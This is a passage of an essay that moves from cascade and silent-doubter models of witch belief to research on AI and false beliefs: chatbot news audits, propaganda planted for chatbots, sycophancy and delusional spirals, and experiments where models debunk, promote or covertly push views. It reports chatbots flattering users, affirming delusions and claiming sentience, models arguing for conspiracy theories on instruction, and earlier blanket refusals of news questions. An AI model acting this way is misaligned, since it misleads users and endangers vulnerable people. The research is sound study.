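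The spell solved a problem of cooperation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a village has 20 young men. Each one who stays to fight spares every man in the group, himself included, a loss of 1, but takes a risk equivalent to a loss of 5. Each man is better off running, so they all run. If they all stayed, each would gain 20 and lose 5. A spell that convinces each man his risk is equivalent to a loss of less than 1 gets them all to stay. In Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra's model, each defender is also more effective when others fight alongside him, so the gain from staying together is even larger.

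"Why Being Wrong Can Be Right" argues that villages that believe in bulletproofing spells survive more often and that other villages copy them, so the belief spreads. But the paper does not measure this. Its evidence is the story of a village that won, and a village whose supposedly bulletproof young men all died would have been less likely to tell its story. Militants use such spells too, so the advantage may partly cancel out. A false belief can also spread through a group without helping it, since most Xhosa men followed a prophecy that led to famine in their nation.

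### Copying and its fragility

An information cascade is a chain in which people copy earlier choices instead of using their own evidence. Economists worked out the theory in two 1992 papers, one by Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. Hong and Henrich cite both papers.

Suppose villagers must say in turn whether a woman is a witch. They start out thinking the chances are even. Each has one private sign, perhaps a dream or an odd look, that is right two times out of three. They hear one another's verdicts but not the reasons. The first villager follows the private sign. If the second villager has the opposite sign, the evidence is balanced, so the second villager tosses a coin.

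Suppose the first two villagers both accuse her. The third sees a sign that she is innocent, but two accusations outweigh one sign, so the third accuses her too. The fourth is in the same position, and so is everyone after that. If the woman is innocent, the first two will both accuse her with probability 2/9 and both clear her with probability 5/9. Otherwise their verdicts cancel and the process starts again with the next pair. The whole village ends up accusing an innocent woman two times in seven.

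A thousand accusations then contain no more evidence than the first two, which put the odds that she is a witch at 2.5 to 1. If a visitor publicly presents evidence of her innocence, of a kind that is right nine times out of ten, the odds drop to about 0.28 to 1. The next villager will clear her even with a private sign against her, and so will everyone after. If a thousand people had each judged independently, one visitor would have made no difference. Spee had made a similar point about the witch courts, which counted many prisoners' repetitions of one rumour as many pieces of evidence.

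Cascades can explain a sudden accusation, or a fashion that appears and disappears quickly. They don't explain the general fear of witches well, because one good piece of public evidence should end a cascade. Villagers went on fearing witches for generations after judges, bishops and Parliament had publicly rejected the charge of witchcraft.

### Silent doubters

In a cascade people say what they think, but social pressure can also lead people to misrepresent what they want or think. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). If enough people do it, a belief can look almost universal when hardly anyone holds it. Kuran used this idea to explain why the fall of the communist governments of eastern Europe in 1989 surprised nearly everyone, including those governments' opponents.

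A town council shows how such a collapse might work. All ten councillors privately doubt that witches exist, but nobody wants to be called an atheist. Each will admit to doubts only after a certain number of others have done so. Those numbers, or thresholds, are

1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

Nobody has a threshold of zero, so nobody speaks, and anyone watching would count ten believers. Then one of the two boldest councillors makes a joke about broomsticks. The other speaks up, which makes two open doubters and brings in the councillor whose threshold is 2. That makes three, and so on until all ten have admitted their doubts, though nobody's private opinion has changed.

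If the councillor with threshold 3 had needed to see four doubters, the same joke would have produced only three, and the other seven would have stayed silent. An observer who knew every councillor's private opinion still couldn't have predicted which outcome would follow. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made this point about riots in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978).

It also matters who speaks first. If the most timid councillor, with threshold 9, somehow makes the first joke, all ten end up as open doubters even with the more cautious colleague, because the others hear an extra voice that they would normally hear only at the end. This may be one reason why a careful clergyman like Hutchinson could make disbelief respectable when bolder sceptics could not.

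For doubts to spread like this, people have to know about each other's doubts. If a clerk secretly polls the councillors and privately tells each one that everybody doubts, no councillor knows that the others have heard, so none can be sure how the others would react to a joke. If the clerk instead reads the result aloud at a meeting, the doubt becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the others doubt and knows that everyone else knows it too. The laughter in the House of Commons in 1736 would have had this effect on any member who was still unsure what his colleagues thought. Public events can also strengthen a belief. The 30,000 people who watched the Inquisition's sentences at Logroño in 1610 were told that witches were real, and saw that everyone around them was being told the same thing.

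Kuran's theory is hard to test because thresholds and private opinions are usually invisible until after the collapse. Almost any outcome can then be explained by assuming the number of silent doubters and the thresholds that would have produced it. Private papers such as the Earl of Chesterfield's sceptical diary offer some independent evidence, but few survive. Pressure to conform later worked against belief too, if Machielsen is right that some gentlemen professed disbelief in witchcraft because others of their class did. There is little sign of widespread hidden doubt among ordinary villagers, and the crowd that killed Ruth Osborne as a witch in 1751 defied the courts to act on its belief.

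### Simulations with AI agents

*The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs* (Bossens, Feng and Ong, 2024) adds AI systems to a model of this kind. It simulates a video platform, called Digico, with 30 agents, of which ten represent AIs and twenty represent humans. Each agent holds one of ten positions on an issue, numbered 0 to 9, and broadcasts messages on the same scale that need not match its position. At each step, an agent sees four other agents' messages and may adopt a position from them, more readily if it is close to its own. After every fifty steps, the program adjusts the agents' messaging strategies to favour those that won the most views. The agents are small neural networks, much simpler than the language models that researchers have tested on real people.

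Bossens and colleagues then gave the AI agents advantages. Without any advantage, the AIs got about a third of the views, as expected from their numbers. When they posted more often, adapted faster and had more influence on the recommendation system, they got at least 80 per cent of the views, and up to 95 per cent when the system gave the most weight to influence.

Attracting views was different from changing minds. Bossens and colleagues measured the share of simulated humans who ended up at position 0, the extreme that the AIs were promoting. It was 5 per cent when the AIs had no advantages and 49 per cent when they had all of them, including never moving from 0. When never moving from 0 was their only advantage, the share was still 48 per cent. When they had all the other advantages and their positions were fixed but not set at 0, it was only 10 per cent, which is what an even spread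 over ten positions would give. In this simulation, the push towards position 0 came almost entirely from the AIs, a third of the population, staying there.

The simulated humans were most vulnerable when they listened to few sources. If the weight they gave to each source never changed, 72 per cent adopted the extreme position, and when most channels could not affect them, 85 per cent did. Penalising agents for messages that did not match their own position cut the share only from 38 to 30 per cent in one set of runs.

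The council example suggests another effect, which Digico was not built to test. If the councillors respond to the *share* of voices expressing doubt, a threshold of 1 in 10 becomes 10 per cent. If ten automated accounts that always affirm that witches exist then join the council's discussion, one joking councillor is only one voice in twenty, or 5 per cent, and nobody follows. The accounts stop ten doubters from finding one another without changing anyone's mind. This only works if the councillors mistake the accounts for people.

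Digico's results depend heavily on how Bossens and colleagues built it. A third of the agents are AIs that all push the same position, which may be far more coordination than a real platform would have. The simulated humans can't ask who is behind a channel or decide that its messages are lies. Most importantly, none of the ten positions is true or false, so the simulated humans never meet evidence against their position, such as the loss of a herd or the failure of a charm. The simulation can therefore show how an opinion spreads, but not how people find out that it is wrong.

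## What has been observed of AI systems and false beliefs in real use

Digico's agents could not be wrong, because none of its ten positions was true, but real chatbots answer questions that have right and wrong answers, so researchers can check them. A chatbot is a program built on a language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to produce plausible continuations of its input. By October 2025 the most popular chatbot, OpenAI's ChatGPT, had 800 million weekly users.

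AI can contribute to false beliefs in at least four ways. A chatbot can give a false answer to a question. Propagandists can fill the web with claims so that chatbots pick them up. A chatbot can agree, day after day, with a user's false belief. And people can use AI to make false articles, pictures and videos and share them. The evidence is best for false answers and for agreement, because both leave a written record.

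### Wrong answers about the news

Published error rates for chatbots range from under 5 per cent to about 81 per cent, mostly because auditors asked different kinds of question. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, began with straightforward ones. Each day for two weeks in February 2026, they had an AI model write multiple-choice questions about details, such as a figure or a place, in that day's stories from six BBC services in different languages. They put the 2,100 questions to six chatbots that could search the web, and four got more than 90 per cent right. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6 per cent, though it had also written the questions. All six did worst in Hindi, where they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

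The researchers then added a false detail to the questions. Chatbots that had scored 88 to 96 per cent now scored 19 to 70 per cent, and the most easily misled one accepted the false detail 64 per cent of the time. Leading questions tend to produce the answers they suggest, and the Carolina forbade anyone to tell prisoners the details of a crime for a similar reason.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asks chatbots only about claims it knows to be false. In NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated the falsehood in 35 per cent of their answers, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. One reason, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), is that most chatbots declined to answer many questions about news and politics in 2024 but answered all of them by 2025. Declining to answer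 had prevented them from correcting falsehoods as well as repeating them. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of a little over 28 per cent for eleven chatbots in January 2026.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, had journalists in 18 countries grade more than 3,000 answers from AI assistants to questions about the news. According to the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), 45 per cent of the answers had at least one significant problem. That total includes answers with missing or misleading attributions (31 per cent) and answers with major inaccuracies (20 per cent), so false statements were much rarer than the 45 per cent figure suggests. The assistants were also improving. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the share of answers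 to the BBC's questions with significant problems fell from 51 per cent in an earlier round to 37 per cent in this one.

These figures can't show whether chatbots leave people worse informed, because they don't compare chatbots with what people would otherwise ask. The American public radio network NPR made that comparison in July 2026, with NewsGuard's help. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. Half of the questions were neutral and half assumed that the story was true. One of the latter asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

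In NPR's test, six chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time on average. They left a story unchallenged less often than search engines did, even though NPR counted a page of search results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the links. Google objected that people rarely ask such questions, which is also a fair criticism of NewsGuard's audits. The objection weakens the comparison between chatbots and search engines less, because both were tested on the same questions.

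Some of the answers that NPR did not count as successes were partly right. When NPR asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly overstayed in France, Meta's chatbot attributed the story to a French magazine that never ran it, and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph of its answer. Published corrections do not always help. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims before and after writing about them, and got misinformation both times.

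### Claims planted for chatbots to find

When Suzgun and colleagues switched off web search, the chatbots' accuracy fell by 31 to 46 per cent. But searching also exposes a chatbot to whatever is on the web, and over 70 per cent of the errors came from finding the wrong source or no relevant source.

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), which covers questions in Icelandic about a contested referendum, describes the best-known attempt to exploit this. A network of Kremlin-linked sites publishes millions of articles a year that hardly anyone reads, apparently for machines to collect. In a 2025 NewsGuard audit, leading chatbots repeated the network's claims in a third of their answers.

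Later research by Alyukov and colleagues attributed such results mainly to data voids, which are questions that reliable sources have barely covered. A chatbot asked about a well-known war finds many good reports that outweigh the planted ones, but if it is asked about a rumour that only propagandists have written about, it may find only their reports. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the example of a Russian claim, used in NewsGuard's tests, that the leader of Moldova's parliament had likened Moldovans to a flock of sheep.

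Search systems need better filters if planted pages overwhelm good ones, but if the good pages don't exist, somebody has to write them. NPR cites a working paper by the political scientist Morgan Wack that supports the explanation that good pages are missing, since chatbots were wrong more often where reliable sources were scarce. In NPR's own test, AI answers largely cited state-controlled sites about as often as search engines listed them.

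Planted text can also end up in a model's training data, where it is harder to trace. The closest evidence is a study in *Nature*, which found that models gave more favourable answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English. The same pattern appeared for other countries with little press freedom. A government that controls most of what people publish in a language may be able to influence models without planting text.

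### Why chatbots agree with their users

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. It comes partly from training. People compare or rate a chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the company adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Since people often prefer to hear that they are right, this training rewards agreement as well as accuracy.

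*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) argues that agreement of this kind could mislead even a perfectly rational user. In an invented example, a woman thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her sister is plotting against her, and asks a chatbot to look through the sister's messages. It picks out five remarks that sound hostile. She considers each of them twice as likely if there is a plot as if there isn't, so the odds double five times, from 1:9 to 32:9, which is a probability of about 78 per cent. Her arithmetic is correct, but she wrongly assumes that the chatbot would have mentioned friendly remarks too. The villagers who heard about successful counter-charms but only half of the failures made the same mistake.

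### Gods, prophets and awakened machines

The most detailed evidence on such conversations comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot, some of them through a support organisation called the Human Line Project. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with OpenAI's GPT-4o. An AI model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the researchers' majority judgement in 78 per cent of the cases they checked.

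All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient, and all but one received messages in which it claimed to have feelings or consciousness. "This isn't standard AI behavior," one chatbot wrote. "This is emergence." One user had a chatbot write a ritual text about a "mythic, poetic, sensuous, holy" being, then repeatedly pasted it into conversations to preserve the same personality. Another tried to found a church and wrote in the voice of a prophet. A third claimed to wake AIs up as "the literal god of realness". In 37.5 per cent of its messages, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had grand significance.

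Some users who held these beliefs blamed particular people or organizations. One came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs and that its employees had to die. The user later died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message, but a devoted user would probably both write such messages and keep talking. The logs can't show whether the user or the chatbot was leading the other.

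The people in these logs all came to talk of awakening, though they had never met. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, so the sample was not random, and most of the identifiable conversations were with the same model. Witchcraft confessions agreed with one another for a comparable reason, because interrogators took their questions from the same handbooks.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, tested whether other models behave better. It gave a range of models 589 excerpts from 18 of these users' conversations and had another AI judge the replies. In the original chats, 86 per cent of the judged replies contained delusional content, such as claims of sentience or support for an impossible theory. The figure was 16 per cent for GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, and 70 per cent for one version of xAI's Grok 4.20.

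Part of that improvement is not real, because the researchers had deliberately chosen stretches in which the chatbot behaved badly. Almost any new set of replies would look better. When they ran GPT-4o again, its figure fell to 50 per cent. The drop from 50 to 16 is therefore a fairer measure of OpenAI's progress, and it is still large. But most of the tests used no more than twenty messages of context, and the real conversations could run to thousands. With 350 earlier messages added, the share of replies that failed to discourage a suicidal user from self-harm rose from 30 to 41 per cent.

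### What doctors have seen

Psychiatrists have begun to publish individual cases. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital after she had gone a week without sleep. She was hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her phone contained thousands of messages with a chatbot, going back three months. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a cold and a slight fever, so the doctors had to look for physical causes as well.

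The other cases are no easier to interpret. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, report that a chatbot backed up the delusions of a man in his thirties during a drug-induced manic episode and contradicted medical advice. They did not consider the chatbot the main cause. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man who already believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. His parents reported only after six weeks of treatment that he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. His illness seems to have come first, and the chatbot may have helped keep it going.

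Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that these episodes arise when a vulnerable person uses an AI system that agrees too readily and invents facts. The published cases fit this explanation, but they also fit the weaker claim that people who are becoming psychotic talk to chatbots because chatbot use is now common. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, points out that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that the case reports cannot show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

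### How often it happens

Only the companies can see enough conversations to estimate how common this is. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 of 800 million people.

OpenAI warns that some of these flagged cases are false alarms, and there can be many of them when a condition is rare. Suppose 1 user in 10,000 has the condition, and the detector finds every such user but also wrongly flags 6 healthy users in every 10,000. The detected rate would be 0.07 per cent, but six out of seven people flagged would be well. Some of those who were ill would have become ill without using ChatGPT.

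*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, looked at beliefs more directly. The researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076 per cent of the conversations, or about 1,140. In 0.048 per cent, or about 720, they found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, including in some conversations where the potential for distortion was only moderate. These rates are low, but at the same rate a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential.

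In the severe cases, some users believed they were prophets, chosen ones or God, and others believed that relatives, colleagues or the government were persecuting them. Claude often replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Users took technical glitches and coincidences as proof, and every event seemed to support the plot, much as both fear and calm counted as evidence against Spee's Gaia. In most cases the user proposed the story, Claude endorsed it, and the user built on the endorsement. Claude seldom invented the story itself.

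The figure of 720 is probably too low. The researchers could see only what people typed, and someone who acts on a false belief may never return to the chat to say so. Historians of witchcraft have the same problem counting families who suspected a neighbour and quietly hung up a charm.

### Fakes, elections and the case that the danger is overstated

In 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They wrote that misinformation was already plentiful and easy to produce, but most people saw little of it. A small minority consumed most of it because they went looking for it. If demand limits how much people consume, extra supply changes little. They argued that more realistic fakes wouldn't matter much either, because people who wanted to deceive could already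 edit photographs and usually managed with cruder methods. They also doubted that personalized messages would be much more persuasive.

The 2024 elections mostly bore them out. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 cases of AI-made political content that the magazine *Wired* had collected from that year's elections. Half involved no intent to deceive, and they judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content about politics and social issues made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections.

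Both counts include only fakes that somebody spotted, so they leave out any convincing ones that nobody questioned. Still, William Mumler's customers recognised dead relatives in his spirit photographs, which supports the sceptics' view that a fake doesn't have to be good if people want it to be real.

AI has increased the supply of text. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers which found that AI had written all or part of about 9 per cent of new articles, usually without disclosure. That figure does not measure how many of the articles were false. NPR reports that at least one pro-Kremlin site has published more since propagandists began to use AI, but more articles do not necessarily mean more readers.

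The argument from demand works less well for chatbots that answer questions, which were new in 2023, because someone who asks a neutral question about a monastery and gets Russian propaganda was not looking for it. By 2025, 7 per cent of people who follow the news online used AI assistants for it, as did 15 per cent of those under 25. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) reports that, before the American midterm elections of 2026, two news researchers complained in *Politico Magazine* that chatbots were presenting partisan talking points as neutral summaries. But NPR's comparison suggests that many of these users would have done no better with a search engine, so the sceptics may still be right about the overall effect.

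Nobody can determine how AI systems affect false beliefs by observing the systems in use. Auditors count wrong answers without knowing who read or believed them. AI companies have no comparison group of similar people who don't use chatbots, and such people would now be hard to find.

People's demand for misinformation limits how far it spreads, but that is also less reassuring when the supplier is a chatbot. Most of the Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' study whose view of reality was at risk were actively asking for confirmation. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, they gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential to distort their view of reality. A chatbot can also keep writing about one user's sister for as long as that user wants to read it, which a publisher couldn't do profitably.

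## Experiments on how AI spreads and corrects false beliefs

Experimenters can randomly assign participants to discuss either a false belief or something else with a chatbot, and measure the belief before and after. Researchers who study real chatbot conversations can't do this. Most of these experiments concern conspiracy theories, which explain events as secret plots by powerful or evil people. The belief that witches belonged to a Devil-worshipping sect was a conspiracy theory in this sense.

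### Talking people out of a conspiracy theory

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. An AI model condensed each answer into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The participant then spent about eight minutes exchanging three rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which had the participant's reasons and instructions to argue against the theory. A comparison group talked to the same model about a neutral topic.

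In the first of two studies, belief fell by 21 per cent of its starting level, compared with 1 per cent in the comparison group, a difference of 16.8 points. In the second study, the difference was 12.3 points. Participants in the first study rated their belief again ten days and two months later, and it had not risen again. About 14 per cent did not return, but even if they had all gone back to their original opinion, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

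This result went against a common view in psychology that people hold conspiracy theories to satisfy a need for certainty or control, and so facts can't change their minds. But the average believer became less sure without giving up the theory. Only 27 per cent of those who discussed their theory in the first study finished below the midpoint of the belief scale.

*Science*, which had published the paper, issued a formal warning to readers in 2026. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the paper and its code used different rules for excluding participants, and that a merging error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026, covering 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and the reduction in belief is still about 20 per cent. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots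 help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

Later replications have generally found a smaller effect than the first study did. Across nine trials, conversations with AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, according to a figure quoted in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026).

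Nearly all the participants were online volunteers who were paid to finish, so these figures include few people who would close the window as soon as a machine disagreed with them. The outcome was also measured with a slider, and some people may have lowered their rating to be polite, though politeness is an unlikely reason to give the same lower rating two months later.

### Whether the facts or the machine's manner did it

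A chatbot is patient, polite and quick, people may think it neutral, and it knows a great deal about whatever theory someone names. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to find out which of these traits mattered by removing them one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. They measured belief only right after the conversation.

In the first experiment, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. When the model was instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoning, the drop was 3.8 points. No other change made a detectable difference. Belief fell by 9.1 points when people knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, 11.9 when they thought they were in a debate, 11.6 when the model was supposed to inform rather than persuade, and 13.8 when its answers were half as long. These comparisons could reliably detect only differences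 of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half the effect of the standard conversation, so these changes may still matter somewhat.

In the second experiment, which used the newer GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about the theory and by 1.4 points in a comparison group that discussed cats and dogs or another unrelated subject. A single page of evidence that answered the participant's own reasons for believing, with no conversation, lowered belief by 11.8 points, which was most of the effect. Reginald Scot could not tailor his evidence this way, because he wrote the same book for all his readers and could not know why a particular reader believed in witches.

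Deference to machines doesn't explain much either. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that talking with an AI reduced belief even when participants thought it was human. In data pooled from three experiments, belief among people with little trust in AI still fell by about 10.7 points more than in the comparison group.

A chatbot's conversational style seems to matter more when the chatbot is wrong. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Giving them a way to check its answers made them more sceptical.

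*Just the Facts* also asked how many of the participant's friends and relatives shared the belief. Among the quarter of participants who reported the most, the conversation still lowered belief by 7.3 points compared with the control group. This is encouraging for correcting mass false beliefs. But unlike an American whose friends all doubt the moon landing, a villager who feared witches in 1600 often could not easily find people who disagreed.

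### Fresh rumours, elections and climate

If the method depends on evidence, it should work badly when there is little evidence available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested this in the days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024 and again after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They recruited 472 Americans who suspected a plot in the first case and 1,042 in the second. Some discussed the suspected plot with an AI model, some read a list of the known facts, and some talked to the model about something else.

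Talking about the suspected plot lowered belief by about 7 points compared with the unrelated conversation in both studies, and by about 6 points compared with the list. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on evidence than with older theories, and more often urged people to wait for facts and asked what would change their minds. This shows that a conversation can lower belief without good counterevidence, although the effect was smaller than for most older theories.

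The later effects were mixed. Two months after the first shooting, police found another gunman near Trump, and people who had discussed the first shooting with the AI were less likely to think that the truth about the second incident would stay hidden. In the Kirk study, the conversations had no detectable effect on beliefs about a church attack a few weeks later, but they lowered belief in conspiracies in general by about 3 points.

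Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, ran two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. Talking with an AI model that addressed their specific claims reduced their confidence more than an unrelated conversation did, and more than a plain statement that they were wrong. Appealing to their values worked about as well as focusing on information, but the model checked their factual claims in both cases, so the experiments don't show that appeals to values work without facts. Confidence fell most among the strongest believers, who also had the most room to change.

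The evidence on climate change is weaker. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) had American adults use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate. How credible they found the material depended mainly on their own characteristics. People who already accepted the scientific consensus gave higher ratings, which suggests that a chatbot may seem most credible to people who don't need correcting.

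None of these experiments was designed to test belief in ghosts, curses or witches. The closest test is Sievert's, which used a video about epilepsy in the Congolese city of Kananga. The video also changed minds by giving people new information that directly addressed their reasons for believing.

### Do corrections backfire?

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues, with more than 10,000 participants, and found none that strengthened the false belief. Some people worry that corrections will do this, an idea that became popular after Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published an earlier experiment in 2010. In that experiment, conservatives who read a correction became more likely to believe that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction.

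Even if corrections do no harm, they may not help. A review of 75 studies found that corrections of false claims about science had an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) dispute that conclusion in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* and argue that such corrections work.

The conversations with AI did not backfire in any group researchers examined. In the 2024 study, the estimated drop in belief ranged from 6.6 points in the least responsive group to 20.5 in the most responsive. Some individuals may still have become more certain, since these are group averages.

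### The same method in reverse

In all of these experiments, researchers instructed the model to argue against a theory that was probably false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues reversed the instructions for some participants in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and talked to a model that argued either for it or against it. The researchers did not include a separate comparison group because those in earlier experiments had barely changed their minds.

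A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards raised participants' belief in a theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against it, a difference that could be due to chance. Ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards, raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. Participants rated the misleading model as better informed and more cooperative than the one that told them the theory was false, but the misleading model had the advantage of agreeing with a suspicion they already had.

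Arguing against a theory was more likely than arguing for it to produce a very large change, with 16 per cent of people moving at least 40 points compared with 7 per cent. In the fourth experiment, people also wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation. Hearing the case against a theory cut the share who would publicly support it by 24 percentage points, while hearing the case for it raised that share by at most 9 points. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, as some of the gentlemen who kept quiet about witches were.

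Immediately after misleading people, the researchers told them they had been misled and used another AI conversation to refute the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its starting level. That is reassuring, but people misled outside a laboratory would seldom get a full admission within minutes.

A simple instruction to use only accurate arguments also helped. GPT-4o then raised belief by only 4.6 points when arguing for a theory, but still lowered it by 11 points when arguing against one. In about 15 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to support the theory, it failed to do so and often argued against it instead. In the rest, it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Only 6 per cent of its claims were false, so a fact-checker who examined them one by one would have found little to correct.

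Newer models differed widely when told to promote a theory and allowed to invent evidence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and lowered belief by 14 points. Whether a conversation with AI corrects or creates a false belief therefore depends largely on what the company trained the model to refuse and what the person running it asked it to do.

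### Competing with champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. Most of the conversations were about British government policy, so they measured opinions rather than false beliefs. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with an AI or a human persuader. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

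AI moved people by about 14 points in the first two experiments, compared with 4.7 for ordinary volunteers and 7.2 for the winners of a persuasion tournament. Professional canvassers moved people by 6.9 points in a later experiment. The strongest human group, 56 elite debaters including four world champions, moved people by 8.3 points. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them and reached 9.7 points, but the gain may have been due to chance.

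The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers made it write at a human pace and length. It normally replied in under a second with nearly 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. With these limits, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted how much people changed their views better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when a persuader made more false claims. This fits the experiment in which GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it refuted them. In both experiments, people responded to what looked like evidence and had no time to check it.

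In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years.

These effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The drop in conspiracy belief in 2024 showed no sign of fading after two months, but researchers did not check again at ten months. A specific fact that undermines a theory may also stay with people longer than a general case for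 a policy.

### Persuasion in everyday use

Participants in all these experiments discussed the topic because researchers asked them to. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search and other common features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After the voters had used it as they liked for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

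For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did this only when the topic fit naturally into the conversation, such as when the user asked about jobs. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end of the eight weeks, one of them had a single conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view.

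The open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.034 for eight weeks of covert argument. These effects correspond to changes of 21 percentage points and 1 percentage point in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The smaller effect could easily be zero, since its 95% interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.
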